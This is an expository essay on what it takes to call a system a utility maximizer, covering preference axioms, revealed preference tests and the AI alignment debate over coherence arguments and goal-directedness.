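# What makes a system a utility maximizer: conditions beyond consistent preferences

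## Preferences, utility functions and maximizing

A utility maximizer is a system that chooses, from the options open to it, the one with the highest utility, a number that is higher for better options. Economists describe shoppers and firms this way, biologists describe foraging animals, and artificial intelligence researchers describe programs. The description is usually based on the consistency of the system's choices, which by a theorem guarantees that some utility function fits them, rather than on knowledge of how the system works. Since almost any behaviour fits some utility function if the describer can freely decide what the utility is about, several writers have required more than consistency before calling a system a utility maximizer. Their proposals build on the standard theory, which starts from rankings of options.

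### From a ranking to a utility function

A preference relation is a ranking of options in which each pair is ordered, tied or left unranked. It is *complete* if it leaves no pair unranked. It is *transitive* if, whenever it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C.

Take someone who prefers an orange to an apple, an apple to a pear, and an orange to a pear. To get a utility function, count for each fruit how many of the three it is at least as good as. The orange gets 3, the apple 2 and the pear 1, and the higher number always goes to the preferred fruit. That is all it means for a utility function to *represent* preferences, and the counting recipe works for any finite set of options with a complete and transitive ranking. (With infinitely many options it can fail. Someone who cares first about the amount of orange juice, and looks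 at the amount of apple juice only to break exact ties, has a complete and transitive ranking that no utility function represents.)

If the person instead prefers the pear to the orange, and their other preferences stay the same, no utility function can represent their preferences. The orange's number would have to exceed the apple's, the apple's would have to exceed the pear's, and the pear's would have to exceed the orange's, so the orange's number would have to be larger than itself.

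Preferences that run in a circle also expose a person to a money pump. The person starts with the orange and pays a cent to swap it for the pear, another cent to swap the pear for the apple, and a third to get the orange back, ending up with the same fruit and three cents less. Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory with a money-pump argument. *Preferences* (*Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, 2006) points out that the argument assumes the next swap is always worth some further sum to the person, however much they have already paid. Someone who notices the pattern and stops after one round still has circular preferences but loses only three cents.

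Completeness is the more doubtful of the two properties. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether they would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. This person need not be indifferent. If they were, adding a trivial bonus to one side should make them prefer it, and it plainly doesn't. No utility function can represent this kind of incompleteness, because any two numbers are either equal, which would mean indifference, or unequal, which would mean a preference. At most, numbers can be assigned so that a preferred option always gets the higher number, though a higher number won't always indicate a preference.

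The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Preferences and Utility*, defends completeness by arguing that an agent has to act, and that by acting it prefers one outcome to the other, explicitly or implicitly. This defence works only if choosing already counts as preferring. A person who knows which of five objects they like best can choose it without ranking the other four, and a person who picks blindly between the pyramids and the panda has chosen without ranking them at all.

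Indifference is not always transitive when an agent can't perceive small differences. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee in a row, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste a one-grain difference, so a drinker who dislikes sugar is indifferent between each cup and the next, but clearly prefers the first to the last. One way to account for this is to keep the utility function and add a threshold, so that a difference in utility counts as a preference only when it is large enough to notice.

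### Utility with and without gambles

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent only the order of the fruits. They make the step from pear to apple look as big as the step from apple to orange, but 100, 7 and −4 represent the same preferences and make the steps look very different. A utility function is *ordinal* if only the order of its values matters. Economists once used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure. Around the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should restrict themselves to order. In the modern sense, utility only represents preferences, so a system can have high utility without feeling anything.

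Questions about gambles bring back some of what Pareto threw out. A gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out four conditions, or axioms, on preferences over gambles:

- Completeness: the person ranks or ties every pair of gambles.
- Transitivity: the rankings of gambles carry over, as with the fruits.
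- Continuity: if the person prefers an orange to an apple and an apple to a pear, some gamble between the orange and the pear is exactly as good to them as the apple for certain.
- Independence: if the person prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same third prospect into both, with the same probability, does not change that.

Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions has a utility function over outcomes such that, of any two gambles, they prefer the one with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

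The textbook's proof of its version of the theorem also gives a method for finding the utilities. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability of the best outcome in the gamble between best and worst that the person considers exactly as good. For example, if an orange is the best outcome, a pear is the worst, and the person is indifferent between an apple for certain and an 80% chance of an orange with a 20% chance of a pear, then the apple has utility 0.8. We can then work out, without asking, whether they would prefer a 60% chance of an apple (otherwise a pear) or a 50% chance of an orange (otherwise a pear). Independence lets us replace the apple with its equivalent gamble, so the 60% chance of an apple is worth a 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% chance of an orange, and the person prefers the 50% chance.

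These utilities are unique up to scale and zero point, as temperatures are. Multiplying all three by 10 and adding 5 puts the pear, apple and orange at 5, 13 and 15 and leaves the ranking of every gamble unchanged. Squaring them instead keeps the pear at 0 and the orange at 1 but lowers the apple to 0.64. The fruits stay in the same order, but a 70% chance of an orange now ranks above an apple for certain, the reverse of this person's preference. Preferences over gambles therefore determine the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, which the order of the fruits alone does not. On every permitted scale, the gap between pear and apple is four times the gap between apple and orange. Utility of this kind is called *cardinal*.

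People often violate the axioms, especially independence. In two choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Yet the two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which yields $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Without that shared part, both choices are between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Someone with these preferences may still rank all four gambles consistently from best to worst, and so have an ordinal utility function over gambles. But no utility function over sums of money has expected values that give that ranking. Whether a consistent chooser "has a utility function" therefore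 depends on which kind of function one means.

### Three claims behind one name

Both results so far concern preferences. The name "utility maximizer" concerns what a system does, and people who use it switch between three claims. The weakest, *representation*, is that a utility function represents the system's preferences. Another, *best choice*, is that the system always takes an option it ranks highest among those available. *Computation*, which requires the most of the system's machinery, is the claim that the system calculates utilities for its options and picks the option with the largest.

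Having preferences that a utility function can represent, reliably choosing the best option, and calculating utilities are different properties. A dieter may consistently rank fruit above cake and still eat the cake. A utility function represents the dieter's preferences, but the dieter does not choose the best option. A household that follows the note "orange if there is one, otherwise an apple, otherwise a pear" always gets its favourite available fruit without calculating utilities. A shopper who scores every option in a spreadsheet but makes arithmetic mistakes calculates utilities without reliably choosing the best option.

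Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, needs a separate assumption to get from the representation of preferences by a utility function to a claim about the best choice. He assumes that a rational agent chooses an option only if there is no other that the agent believes available and prefers. He shows why this assumption matters with a definition he himself calls silly, on which "prefers A to B" means "expects more money from A than from B". Preferences in this sense satisfy the coherence axioms automatically, whether or not they guide the agent's choices. Suppose a ticket pays $2 if a fair coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible stopping point adds one dollar to the expected payment (half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8), and the sum has no limit, so an agent who always chose the "preferred" option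 would pay any price for the ticket. The same agent would never buy insurance for more than its expected payout.

The doctrine of *revealed preference* defines preference through choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to leave out mental states and say that an agent prefers A to B if it takes A when B is available. This merges representation and best choice, because under this definition a system cannot choose against its preferences. A dieter who chooses cake, for example, prefers cake. A reviewer of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes the view as leaving no gap between what an agent chooses and what he prefers.

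The remaining test is whether choices in different situations agree. They can disagree for innocent reasons. In the Stanford encyclopedia's entry, a polite dinner guest named Erna declines the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple when there is also an orange. Judged by her choices alone, she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. Most people would say that taking the last apple and taking one of two fruits are different options, and in Erna's case they'd be right. But if options can be redescribed this way without limit, any behaviour can be made to look consistent.

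Philosophers and economists disagree over whether preferences are states of mind or only patterns in choice. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that philosophers typically hold the mental view and economists the behavioural one. He argues that the mental reading is better for describing what agents do, but that advice on how to choose needs the behavioural reading. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, goes further and argues that even those who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires should accept the economists' view. An objection to the behavioural view is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A student's choice of degree reveals a preference for certain outcomes only to someone who knows what the student expects the degree to lead to.

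The dispute affects what counts as a maximizer. On a strict mental view, machines and plants have no preferences, however orderly their behaviour, while on the behavioural view orderly behaviour is enough. Neither view settles whether a system computes anything. According to the entry on utility functions at LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of AI alignment takes place, the concept may apply to a system that does not store a utility function anywhere.

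### Testing choices for consistency

Revealed preference theory provides a practical test that requires only the subject's purchases at known prices, so experimenters can run it on animals as well as shoppers. A basket is *revealed preferred* to another if the buyer chose it when the other cost no more, and *strictly* revealed preferred if the other cost less. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that no chain of baskets, each revealed preferred to the next, ends in a basket that is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

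Suppose someone has 8 to spend on each of two days.

| | Price of an orange | Price of an apple | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 oranges, 2 apples | 8 | 7 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 2 | 2 oranges, 3 apples | 8 | 7 |

On Monday the buyer could have had Tuesday's basket for 7 and spent the remaining 1 on another apple. Assuming that more fruit is better, Monday's basket must rank strictly above Tuesday's. On Tuesday the buyer could have had Monday's basket for 7, plus another orange, so Tuesday's must rank strictly above Monday's. These choices contradict each other and violate GARP. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in their survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that when goods come only in whole units, even a utility maximizer can violate GARP, since leftover money may buy nothing. In this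 example the leftover money buys another fruit, so the choices still contradict each other.

The test also depends on the assumption that more is better. Without it, any purchases would pass, because the buyer could be indifferent between all baskets. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that, under this assumption, a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous utility function, rising with every good, that ranks each purchase at least as high as everything else the buyer could have afforded.

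A second buyer shows that a utility function can fit someone's purchases and have little to do with the person. This buyer chooses 2 oranges and 4 apples on Monday, and 4 oranges and 2 apples on Tuesday. Each basket costs 8 on the day it is bought and would have cost 10 on the other day, so the two choices don't conflict. One utility function that fits them assigns each basket the lower of its cost at Monday's prices and its cost at Tuesday's. Both purchases score 8, and no basket within the budget on either day can score more. Afriat's general construction also builds the function from prices, with suitable weights for each observation.

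Real records often violate GARP, and a pass-or-fail test doesn't show how badly. Afriat's efficiency index, from 1973, measures this. For a given fraction *e*, a purchase counts as revealed preferred only to baskets that cost at most *e* times what the buyer spent. The index is the highest *e* at which the contradictions disappear, so a record with no contradictions scores 1. For the first buyer, the threshold at *e* = 0.9 is 7.2. The other basket costs 7 on both days, which is strictly below the threshold, so the contradiction remains. At *e* = 7/8 the threshold is exactly 7, so each basket is revealed at least as good as the other, but neither is revealed strictly better. A tie between the baskets fits both days, so the index is 7/8, or 0.875.

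*Rationalizability, cost-rationalizability, and Afriat's efficiency index* shows that the number can be interpreted in terms of money spent beyond what the buyer's level of utility required. If the two baskets are equally good, the buyer twice paid 8 for something that 7 would have bought. Dziewulski and colleagues report that the index can also be interpreted in terms of differences too small to notice, which would make this buyer like the coffee drinker.

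The second buyer scores a perfect 1, but the simple habit of spending half the money on each fruit would produce the same purchases. At Monday's prices that gives 2 oranges and 4 apples, and at Tuesday's 4 oranges and 2 apples. Someone who follows this habit passes GARP at any prices and any budget without comparing two baskets. A utility function represents their choices, and they always choose the best basket if preference is defined as whatever choice reveals, but they compute no utilities. This leaves open which of the three claims we make when we call a system a utility maximizer, and what the system needs besides consistency to count as one.

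## Why consistent preferences do not settle the question

Some writers on AI have treated consistency as enough, at least for machines much more capable than people. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines a simple argument for this view. According to the argument, a system whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory will in some situations throw away things it values, like the person who paid three cents to get their own orange back. A highly capable system won't do that, so it will behave as if it maximized expected utility. Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, points out that avoiding such losses doesn't determine what a system prefers, since any consistent preference order would prevent them.

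### A utility function for a twitching robot

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed how to construct a utility function that a system maximizes whatever it does. The construction starts from the system's *policy*, the rule that determines which action it takes after each possible *history*, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. For each history *h* and action *a*, let U(*h*, *a*) be 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 if it doesn't. A system that follows its policy scores 1 at every step, which is the highest score possible, so no other policy does better.

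Suppose a robot runs for three seconds and can either twitch or lie still in each second, which makes eight possible runs. Its policy is to twitch whatever has happened before, so we can build a utility function U from that policy by scoring each twitch 1 and each still second 0. The run with three twitches scores 3, and every other run scores less. The robot always twitches three times, so it maximizes U perfectly. A robot that always lay still would be an equally perfect maximizer of a different function, which scores each still second 1 and each twitch 0.

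The construction needs to be changed if the robot's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose that lying still in the first second would save enough battery for the robot to run for five seconds instead of three. Lying still for one second and then twitching for four would score 4, so the robot would no longer be maximizing U by twitching three times for a score of 3. We can fix this by having U assign 0 to everything after the first departure from the policy. The three twitches still score 3, but the longer run now scores 0. We can define U this way because we have put no limits on what it may be about.

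Shah imagined an even less purposeful robot, one whose motors are driven by a random number generator. If it breaks down after an hour, we can say that it wanted exactly that sequence of twitches, followed by a breakdown at that moment. Or we can say that it was indifferent between all outcomes, so nothing it did could have been a mistake.

Money pumps don't show that such a system's preferences are inconsistent either. Someone who pays to end up where they started may prefer the history that includes the round trip to all others. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) mentions people who pay to fly to Paris and then pay again to fly home. The airline has not exploited them, because they wanted to visit Paris for a bit and come back.

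Shah regards the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as a way to describe choices compactly, which also shows why U is so uninformative. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs to choose between, but if the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 100 outcomes covers them all. If the choices also meet the other axioms, 100 numbers cover the infinitely many gambles over those outcomes. U is no more compact than the robot's policy. A robot that acts ten times, with two possible actions each time, could face 1,023 different histories, and U has to specify which action scores 1 in each of them, which is exactly the information the policy already contained. We have to know what the robot will do to write U down, so we can't use U to predict it.

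Shah's argument can be set out in three lines:

1. For every policy there is a utility function over histories and actions that the policy maximizes.
2. Some policies are not goal-directed. The twitching robot's is one, and another is to take whichever option has the label "A".
3. So the fact that a system maximizes some utility function does not imply that it is goal-directed.

Shah relies on intuition for the meaning of "goal-directed". Grace describes it as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The first premise is a mathematical result, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to call the twitching robot goal-directed.

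The conclusion covers only systems about which we know nothing more than that some utility function fits their behaviour. Shah expects that a system which stores a utility function explicitly and maximizes it will usually be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple for a system to store it. The conclusion also doesn't imply that advanced AI will lack goals. People may build machines with goals because they want things done, though the axioms don't imply that they will. In Shah's view, even knowing that a system is intelligent isn't enough to show that it has goals, since it could contain an excellent model of the world that never affects what it does. His argument limits the reasons people can give for expecting goal-directed AI, but in a comment under Grace's essay he writes that the argument alone shouldn't much change how likely anyone thinks such AI is.

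### Universal or informative

The philosopher Adrian Piper had posed much the same problem as a dilemma ten years earlier, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* (2008). Her target is a principle she calls (U): ["If a rational agent acts, she maximizes utility."]

If utility can come from anything a person might want for its own sake, then whatever someone does, we can say that she wanted to do just that. The principle that people maximize utility then covers all behaviour and rules nothing out. If some ends don't count, some behaviour fails to maximize utility. The principle then has content, but it no longer applies to everything people do.

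One way out is to put no limits on individual ends and require only that a person's ends fit together. A gambling addict who stakes everything on winning the lottery, and so loses the means to do anything else he cares about, seems to fail this requirement. Piper replies that such a failure never has to show in behaviour. If someone pursues an end that conflicts with how he has ordered his ends, he may be pursuing an end that isn't his own, as wives traditionally did for their husbands, sometimes despite strong objections. If the end is his own, his pursuit of it is evidence that he has changed the order, and a revealed preference theorist treats that evidence as conclusive.

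This reply works only if the ranking can change whenever behaviour seems to violate it. If the ranking has to stay the same for a while, behaviour can violate it, as when the shopper's purchases violated GARP. But those purchases conflict only if his tastes stayed the same overnight and he always wanted more fruit. These assumptions restrict what he may want and when he may change his mind, so the example supports Piper's claim that the theory gets its content from restrictions.

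Piper objects to philosophers who want utility theory to explain all action, though not to its use as a guide to investments or insurance. She does not say which ends to exclude. Excluding some ends means the theory no longer covers all action. Anyone who wants the term "utility maximizer" to distinguish some systems from others can accept that, but they still have to choose a restriction and defend it.

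### Does consistency push systems towards goals?

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be consistent, but thinks we can still learn something about a system's behaviour from knowing that it is consistent. Her first objection to Shah's argument is that it concerns what is logically possible, while people who worry about AI want to know what is likely. A consideration can make some behaviour much more probable without ruling any out.

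Her second objection is that a system's consistency depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can find a consistent story about it. Grace imagines a bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. An observer could say that the bot likes agreeing to things. But if the bot actually wants the user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these wants differently in different comparisons, then by its own standards it has wasted a dollar a week and has a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and it may lose out to competitors that waste less.

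Grace also expects such changes to lead towards more goal-directed behaviour. Suppose a creature will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones. A trader can sell it a red ball for fifteen, buy the ball back for ten, and gain five blue balls each time. If the creature changes, Grace thinks it is much more likely to settle on a fixed price, such as twelve, than to start valuing some elaborate sequence of trades. It would then want roughly what it wanted before and waste less in getting it. She calls this a guess, and admits that the pressure towards consistency can't be very strong, because humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, as their choices in Allais's gambles show.

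All this requires that a system have preferences apart from its behaviour. To show that this makes sense, Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars are behaving the same way, but we expect the second to move once its couple agrees. The example is persuasive partly because the cars contain people, and we already know how to find out what people want. With a robot, we would first have to know which parts of its machinery to count as wants.

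Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, presses this point in a comment under Grace's essay, arguing that we lack an explanation of what it means for a real system to be a consistent maximizer of expected utility. Without one, he says, a better argument that AI systems will become maximizers doesn't help. He notes that when Grace tries to define an internal preference in a footnote, she describes it as a tendency to produce certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is still behaviour.

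Ngo compares utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good, and real people can die of too much damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that if a theorem showed doctors how to use health points to set priorities among patients, it would be a great advance, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that such a number might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but thought it would mislead anyone trying to design an artificial liver, because it contains nothing about cells or tissues. Similarly, he accepts that utilities are useful in economics but doubts that they help explain how minds work.

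In the same comments, Grace and Shah found that they disagreed less than it had seemed. Grace distinguished systems that *weakly* have goals, because outcomes make some difference to some of their decisions, from systems that *strongly* have goals and pursue them consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that consistency gives the weak systems a reason to become more like the strong ones, though neither he nor Grace knew how powerful that reason is. He objected to an earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. In her later summary for AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, Grace accepts that consistency doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

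In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez had already proposed a test that doesn't require looking inside the system. A system is goal-directed, on this test, if the best way to predict it is to model it as a maximizer of expected utility. "Best" can mean quickest. Most people can guess a chess program's next move faster by asking which move would win than by working through its code by hand. "Best" can also mean shortest. A computer program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts the twitching robot perfectly. A program that models the world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch and picks the one with the highest utility would be much longer and predict no better. The robot therefore fails the test, even though Shah's utility function fits its behavior.

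Shah replied that many of his relatives have no better model of their laptops than that the laptops are pursuing some goal, and that this is no reason to fear the laptops. His reply counts against the version of the test that depends on what the observer knows, but less against the version about program length, because the shortest program that predicts a laptop does not depend on what its owner understands. Another commenter argued that we can only check whether the maximizer model predicts a system well by working out what the system does, and by then we may already know what we wanted to learn.

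### Gaps in the ranking

Everyone in that exchange assumed that a system that avoids waste has a utility function. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that it may have none. Writers on AI often cite theorems to claim that any agent without a utility function is liable to choose *dominated* strategies, meaning strategies for which an available alternative leads to something the agent prefers. Thornley examined those theorems and found that none implies this.

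The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes completeness and does not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The closest result is the complete class theorem, under which a policy that is not dominated must maximize expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness, so it matters a great deal whether incomplete preferences lead to losses.

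Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that gaps in people's preferences are common in ordinary life. They want to revise orthodox decision theory, which gives people with such gaps no advice. Lederman (2023) develops a theory of choice under uncertainty for these people in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, and asks whether a new puzzle about their choices shows that rationality requires complete preferences.

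We can picture a gap as an imprecise exchange rate. For example, a job seeker who cares about enjoyment and money might be able to say only that each deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight.

| Job | Enjoyment | Money | Score with 60% on money | Score with 60% on enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Accounting | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Accounting with a raise | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |

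She prefers one job to another only if it scores higher at both ends of the range. So she prefers accounting with the raise to accounting without it, and ranks neither against music.

Now suppose she must first accept or decline accounting with the raise. If she declines, she can choose between music and accounting without the raise. She can decline the first offer without going against her preferences, since she doesn't prefer it to music. She can then also choose accounting without the raise, since she doesn't prefer music to that either. If she does both, she ends up without a raise she could have had. Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997.

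Thornley answers that her preferences permit this path but don't require it. She can follow a rule of never choosing an option that she ranks below one she has already turned down. After declining the raise, she won't take the accounting job without it, so she chooses music. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she didn't prefer the accounting job to music.

Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule would make her act against a preference only if it excluded Y, because Y is worse than X, and left her with Z, which is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, both options are worse than X, and she would have taken X if she had known what was coming. So the rule never conflicts with a preference for an agent that has transitive preferences, knows which offers it will get, and can reason backwards from them. Such an agent avoids the money pump, even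 though no utility function represents its preferences.

Some critics object that an agent with no preference between two things will swap them in either direction, so a trader can lead it in a circle. But an agent can lack a preference between two jobs and still prefer one of them with a raise to the same job without it, which gives it a reason to refuse the last swap. Others object that the rule demands too much foresight and memory, and that it would be simpler to have complete preferences. Thornley replies that if an agent loses out because it didn't know what offers were coming, the problem may be its knowledge, not its preferences.

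*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) poses a more serious challenge. Wentworth had once described an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom pizza, or the reverse, and had seen nothing wrong with it. He now thinks he was mistaken, because such an agent could better satisfy its original preferences by committing in advance to more complete ones.

The job seeker's case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a coin decides where she starts. On heads she holds the plain accounting job and may swap it for music. On tails she holds the music job and may swap it for accounting with the raise. She has four plans:

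| Plan | What she gets | Average score with 60% on money | Average score with 60% on enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never swap | Accounting or music | 5 | 5 |
| Always swap | Music or accounting with a raise | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Swap only on heads | Music for certain | 4 | 6 |
| Swap only on tails | Accounting, with or without a raise | 6.3 | 4.2 |

Always swapping gives her the same chance of music as never swapping, and a better-paid accounting job, so never swapping is a dominated strategy. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent it if she applies the rule one choice at a time, because she hasn't turned anything down before the coin lands. To avoid it, she has to compare whole plans in advance.

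But she can compare plans without filling the gap in her preferences. None of the other three plans is better than another at both ends of her range, so she can pick any of them and stick to it even though she still can't rank music against accounting. Wentworth and Lorell are right that the stubborn trader loses something, but she can avoid that loss without completing her preferences, so their argument doesn't establish that she needs a utility function.

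Her choices would nevertheless look like those of someone with a utility function. If she always swaps, she acts exactly like someone who gives enjoyment 52% of the weight and money 48%. For that person, music scores 5.2, plain accounting 4.8 and accounting with the raise 5.28, so both swaps are improvements. Shah's construction, which assigns 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, would fit her too. So although no utility function represents her preferences, as Thornley claims, one can represent her behaviour. A gap in her ranking can therefore disqualify her as a utility maximizer only if something besides her behaviour determines her preferences.

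## Limits on what the utility function may be about

The twitching robot is a perfect maximizer only because we let its utility function depend on its own twitches. One remedy is to restrict what a utility function may depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) proves what follows when utility may depend only on the final state.

### Utility that depends only on the end

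The theorem applies to a world that is in one of several states at each moment. A system sees the current state and acts, and the state and action together fully determine the next state. The system's policy can depend only on the time and the current state. Only the state the world is in when time runs out has value. A policy is optimal for a given set of values if, from every state and at every time, it leads to the most valuable final state that can still be reached.

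In the smallest interesting case, a robot is in either the kitchen or the bedroom, and at each step it can stay or change rooms. Its policy is always to stay. If it is in the kitchen before the last step, staying is optimal only if the kitchen is worth at least as much as the bedroom. If it is in the bedroom, staying is optimal only if the bedroom is worth at least as much as the kitchen. So the policy is optimal only if the two rooms are worth the same. But then it makes no difference where the robot ends up, and every policy is optimal.

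A robot that always changes rooms fails in the same way. A robot that always goes to the kitchen passes, because its behavior maximizes utility if, say, the kitchen is worth 1 and the bedroom 0. Only the last step matters here, because the robot can reach either room in one step. It could wander back and forth all day and still pass if it ended in the kitchen. In a larger house, where the kitchen might be ten steps away, it would have to set off early enough to arrive by the last step.

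The general theorem identifies exactly which policies fail. A policy is inconsistent between states A and B if, at the same point in time, it moves to A from one state where it could have moved to B, and to B from another state where it could have moved to A. The proof works backwards from the final states, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state the system can still reach from it. So if an optimal policy is inconsistent between A and B, they must be worth the same, and so must the two final states the policy reaches from them.

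These equalities can form chains. Suppose the only way between the kitchen and the bedroom is through a hall. If the robot always stays where it is, its choices at the last step show that the kitchen is worth the same as the hall, and the hall the same as the bedroom. The kitchen and the bedroom must then be worth the same, although the robot never picks one when the other is available. If chains like this link all the final states, the policy is optimal only for a *flat* utility function, which gives everything the same value. Otherwise, the final states fall into groups that the policy ranks without cycles, and numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function for which the policy is optimal.

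The result also covers systems that are nearly optimal. If the robot that always stays put gets within 0.1 of the best possible value from either room, the values of the two rooms can differ by at most 0.1.

All of this holds only if the robot gets no rewards along the way. Suppose ending in the kitchen is worth 1 point and ending in the bedroom 0, but the robot also gets 2 points for every step in which it stays where it is. Changing rooms forfeits 2 points and gains at most 1, so staying put is optimal even though the rooms differ in value. As in Shah's construction, we can make any policy optimal by rewarding each of its steps heavily enough to outweigh everything that comes later.

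Wentworth and Lorell therefore think that calling something a maximizer is informative when the utility is about something specific, especially something far off in time. The robot that always stays put can only be maximizing something immediate, such as its own next step. Critics who say that anything maximizes some utility function usually miss this point, in Wentworth and Lorell's view. The pair compare the restriction to electricity, where we can produce any electric field by placing charges in the right spots, but the field in the empty space between charges has to obey strict equations. In a comment, one of them adds that the system may also value things along the way, provided there are long stretches in which nothing counts toward its utility.

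### What belongs to the final state

The restriction excludes policies only if the final state omits some information about what the robot did. Suppose the robot has a battery that loses one unit of charge with each change of room, and the remaining charge counts as part of the final state. Always staying put is now optimal for a utility function that values a full battery, and always changing rooms is optimal for one that values an empty battery, so the restriction no longer excludes either policy. The robot may well stay still to save energy, but we can't use the theorem to find out whether it cares about its battery.

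A twitching robot can still count as a utility maximizer when utility depends only on the final state. If its twitches don't affect that state, every policy leads to the same outcome, so twitching is optimal whatever utilities are assigned to final states. A utility function restricts what a system does only if the system's choices affect how much utility it gets.

A commenter under the post points out that the restriction also excludes no policies in a world where paths never rejoin. For example, a maze in which a robot turns left or right three times and no two routes meet again has seven forks and eight end points. There are 128 policies, one for each way of choosing a turn at every fork, and each is optimal for some utility function that isn't constant. One such function starts every end point at zero and subtracts one point for each turn on the way there that departs from the policy.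 From any fork, a robot that follows the policy from then on loses no further points, so it can't do better.

A similar problem arises when we have watched a system only once. If we have only seen the robot sit in the kitchen, it may simply want to be there. The theorem excludes the robot's policy because of what it would do in the bedroom, so to apply it we need to know how the system would behave in situations it may never encounter.

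We can also undo the restriction by letting the final state record the past. In an example from the comments, someone can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and can reach prize room A or B from either. They choose A from the front door and B from the side door, so the rooms must be worth the same if only the room counts. Now suppose A is straight ahead of the front door and B is straight ahead of the side door. If A is worth 5, B is worth 4, and having walked straight adds 3, then A scores 8 and B scores 4 from the front door, while A scores 5 and B scores 7 from the side door. The same choices are now optimal, because reaching room A by two different routes counts as two different final states.

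Because the basic laws of physics are reversible, the exact state of the world on 1 January 2050 depends in principle on everything that people do until then, so every final state might seem to be a record of this kind. Someone who wants never to use their little finger could be described as wanting some extremely complicated arrangement of air molecules on that day. The commenter who raises this point calls it an irrelevant technicality, since many courses of action lead to final states that nobody could tell apart by measurement. A person who cares about what a ledger says in 2050 could do whatever they liked for 25 years and then alter the ledger. If nobody could ever alter it, caring about the ledger would just be a way of caring about the past. A reply in defense of the post is that the theorem assumes a system that sees the whole state at every step, and no real system sees every molecule.

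Another commenter argues that distance in time doesn't help, because we can assign the highest utility to exactly the effects that any given system has on some distant part of the future. On this view, a system is a maximizer only relative to the properties we have decided to count. The reply from Wentworth and Lorell's side is that their theorem needs only a notion of what is far away, not a list of favoured resources. That is true of the proof, which works for any set of states. But in the battery and two-door examples, the verdict on a given robot changes with the set of states we choose, so the commenter is right that someone has to choose the set before the theorem can exclude anything.

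### Caring about how things get there

Restricting the utility function to final states also excludes preferences that many people have. A person who refuses to lie, whatever the consequences, cares about what they do on the way to the final state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that we can fit such a person into the standard theory by including the lie in the description of every outcome of lying. Outcomes are then histories rather than final states.

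A utility function over histories doesn't have to be trivial, as long as it ignores most of what happens in them. For example, a woman might like to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pay a dollar every Saturday and every Monday to swap. Nobody is exploiting her, because she gets the shirt she wants each time.

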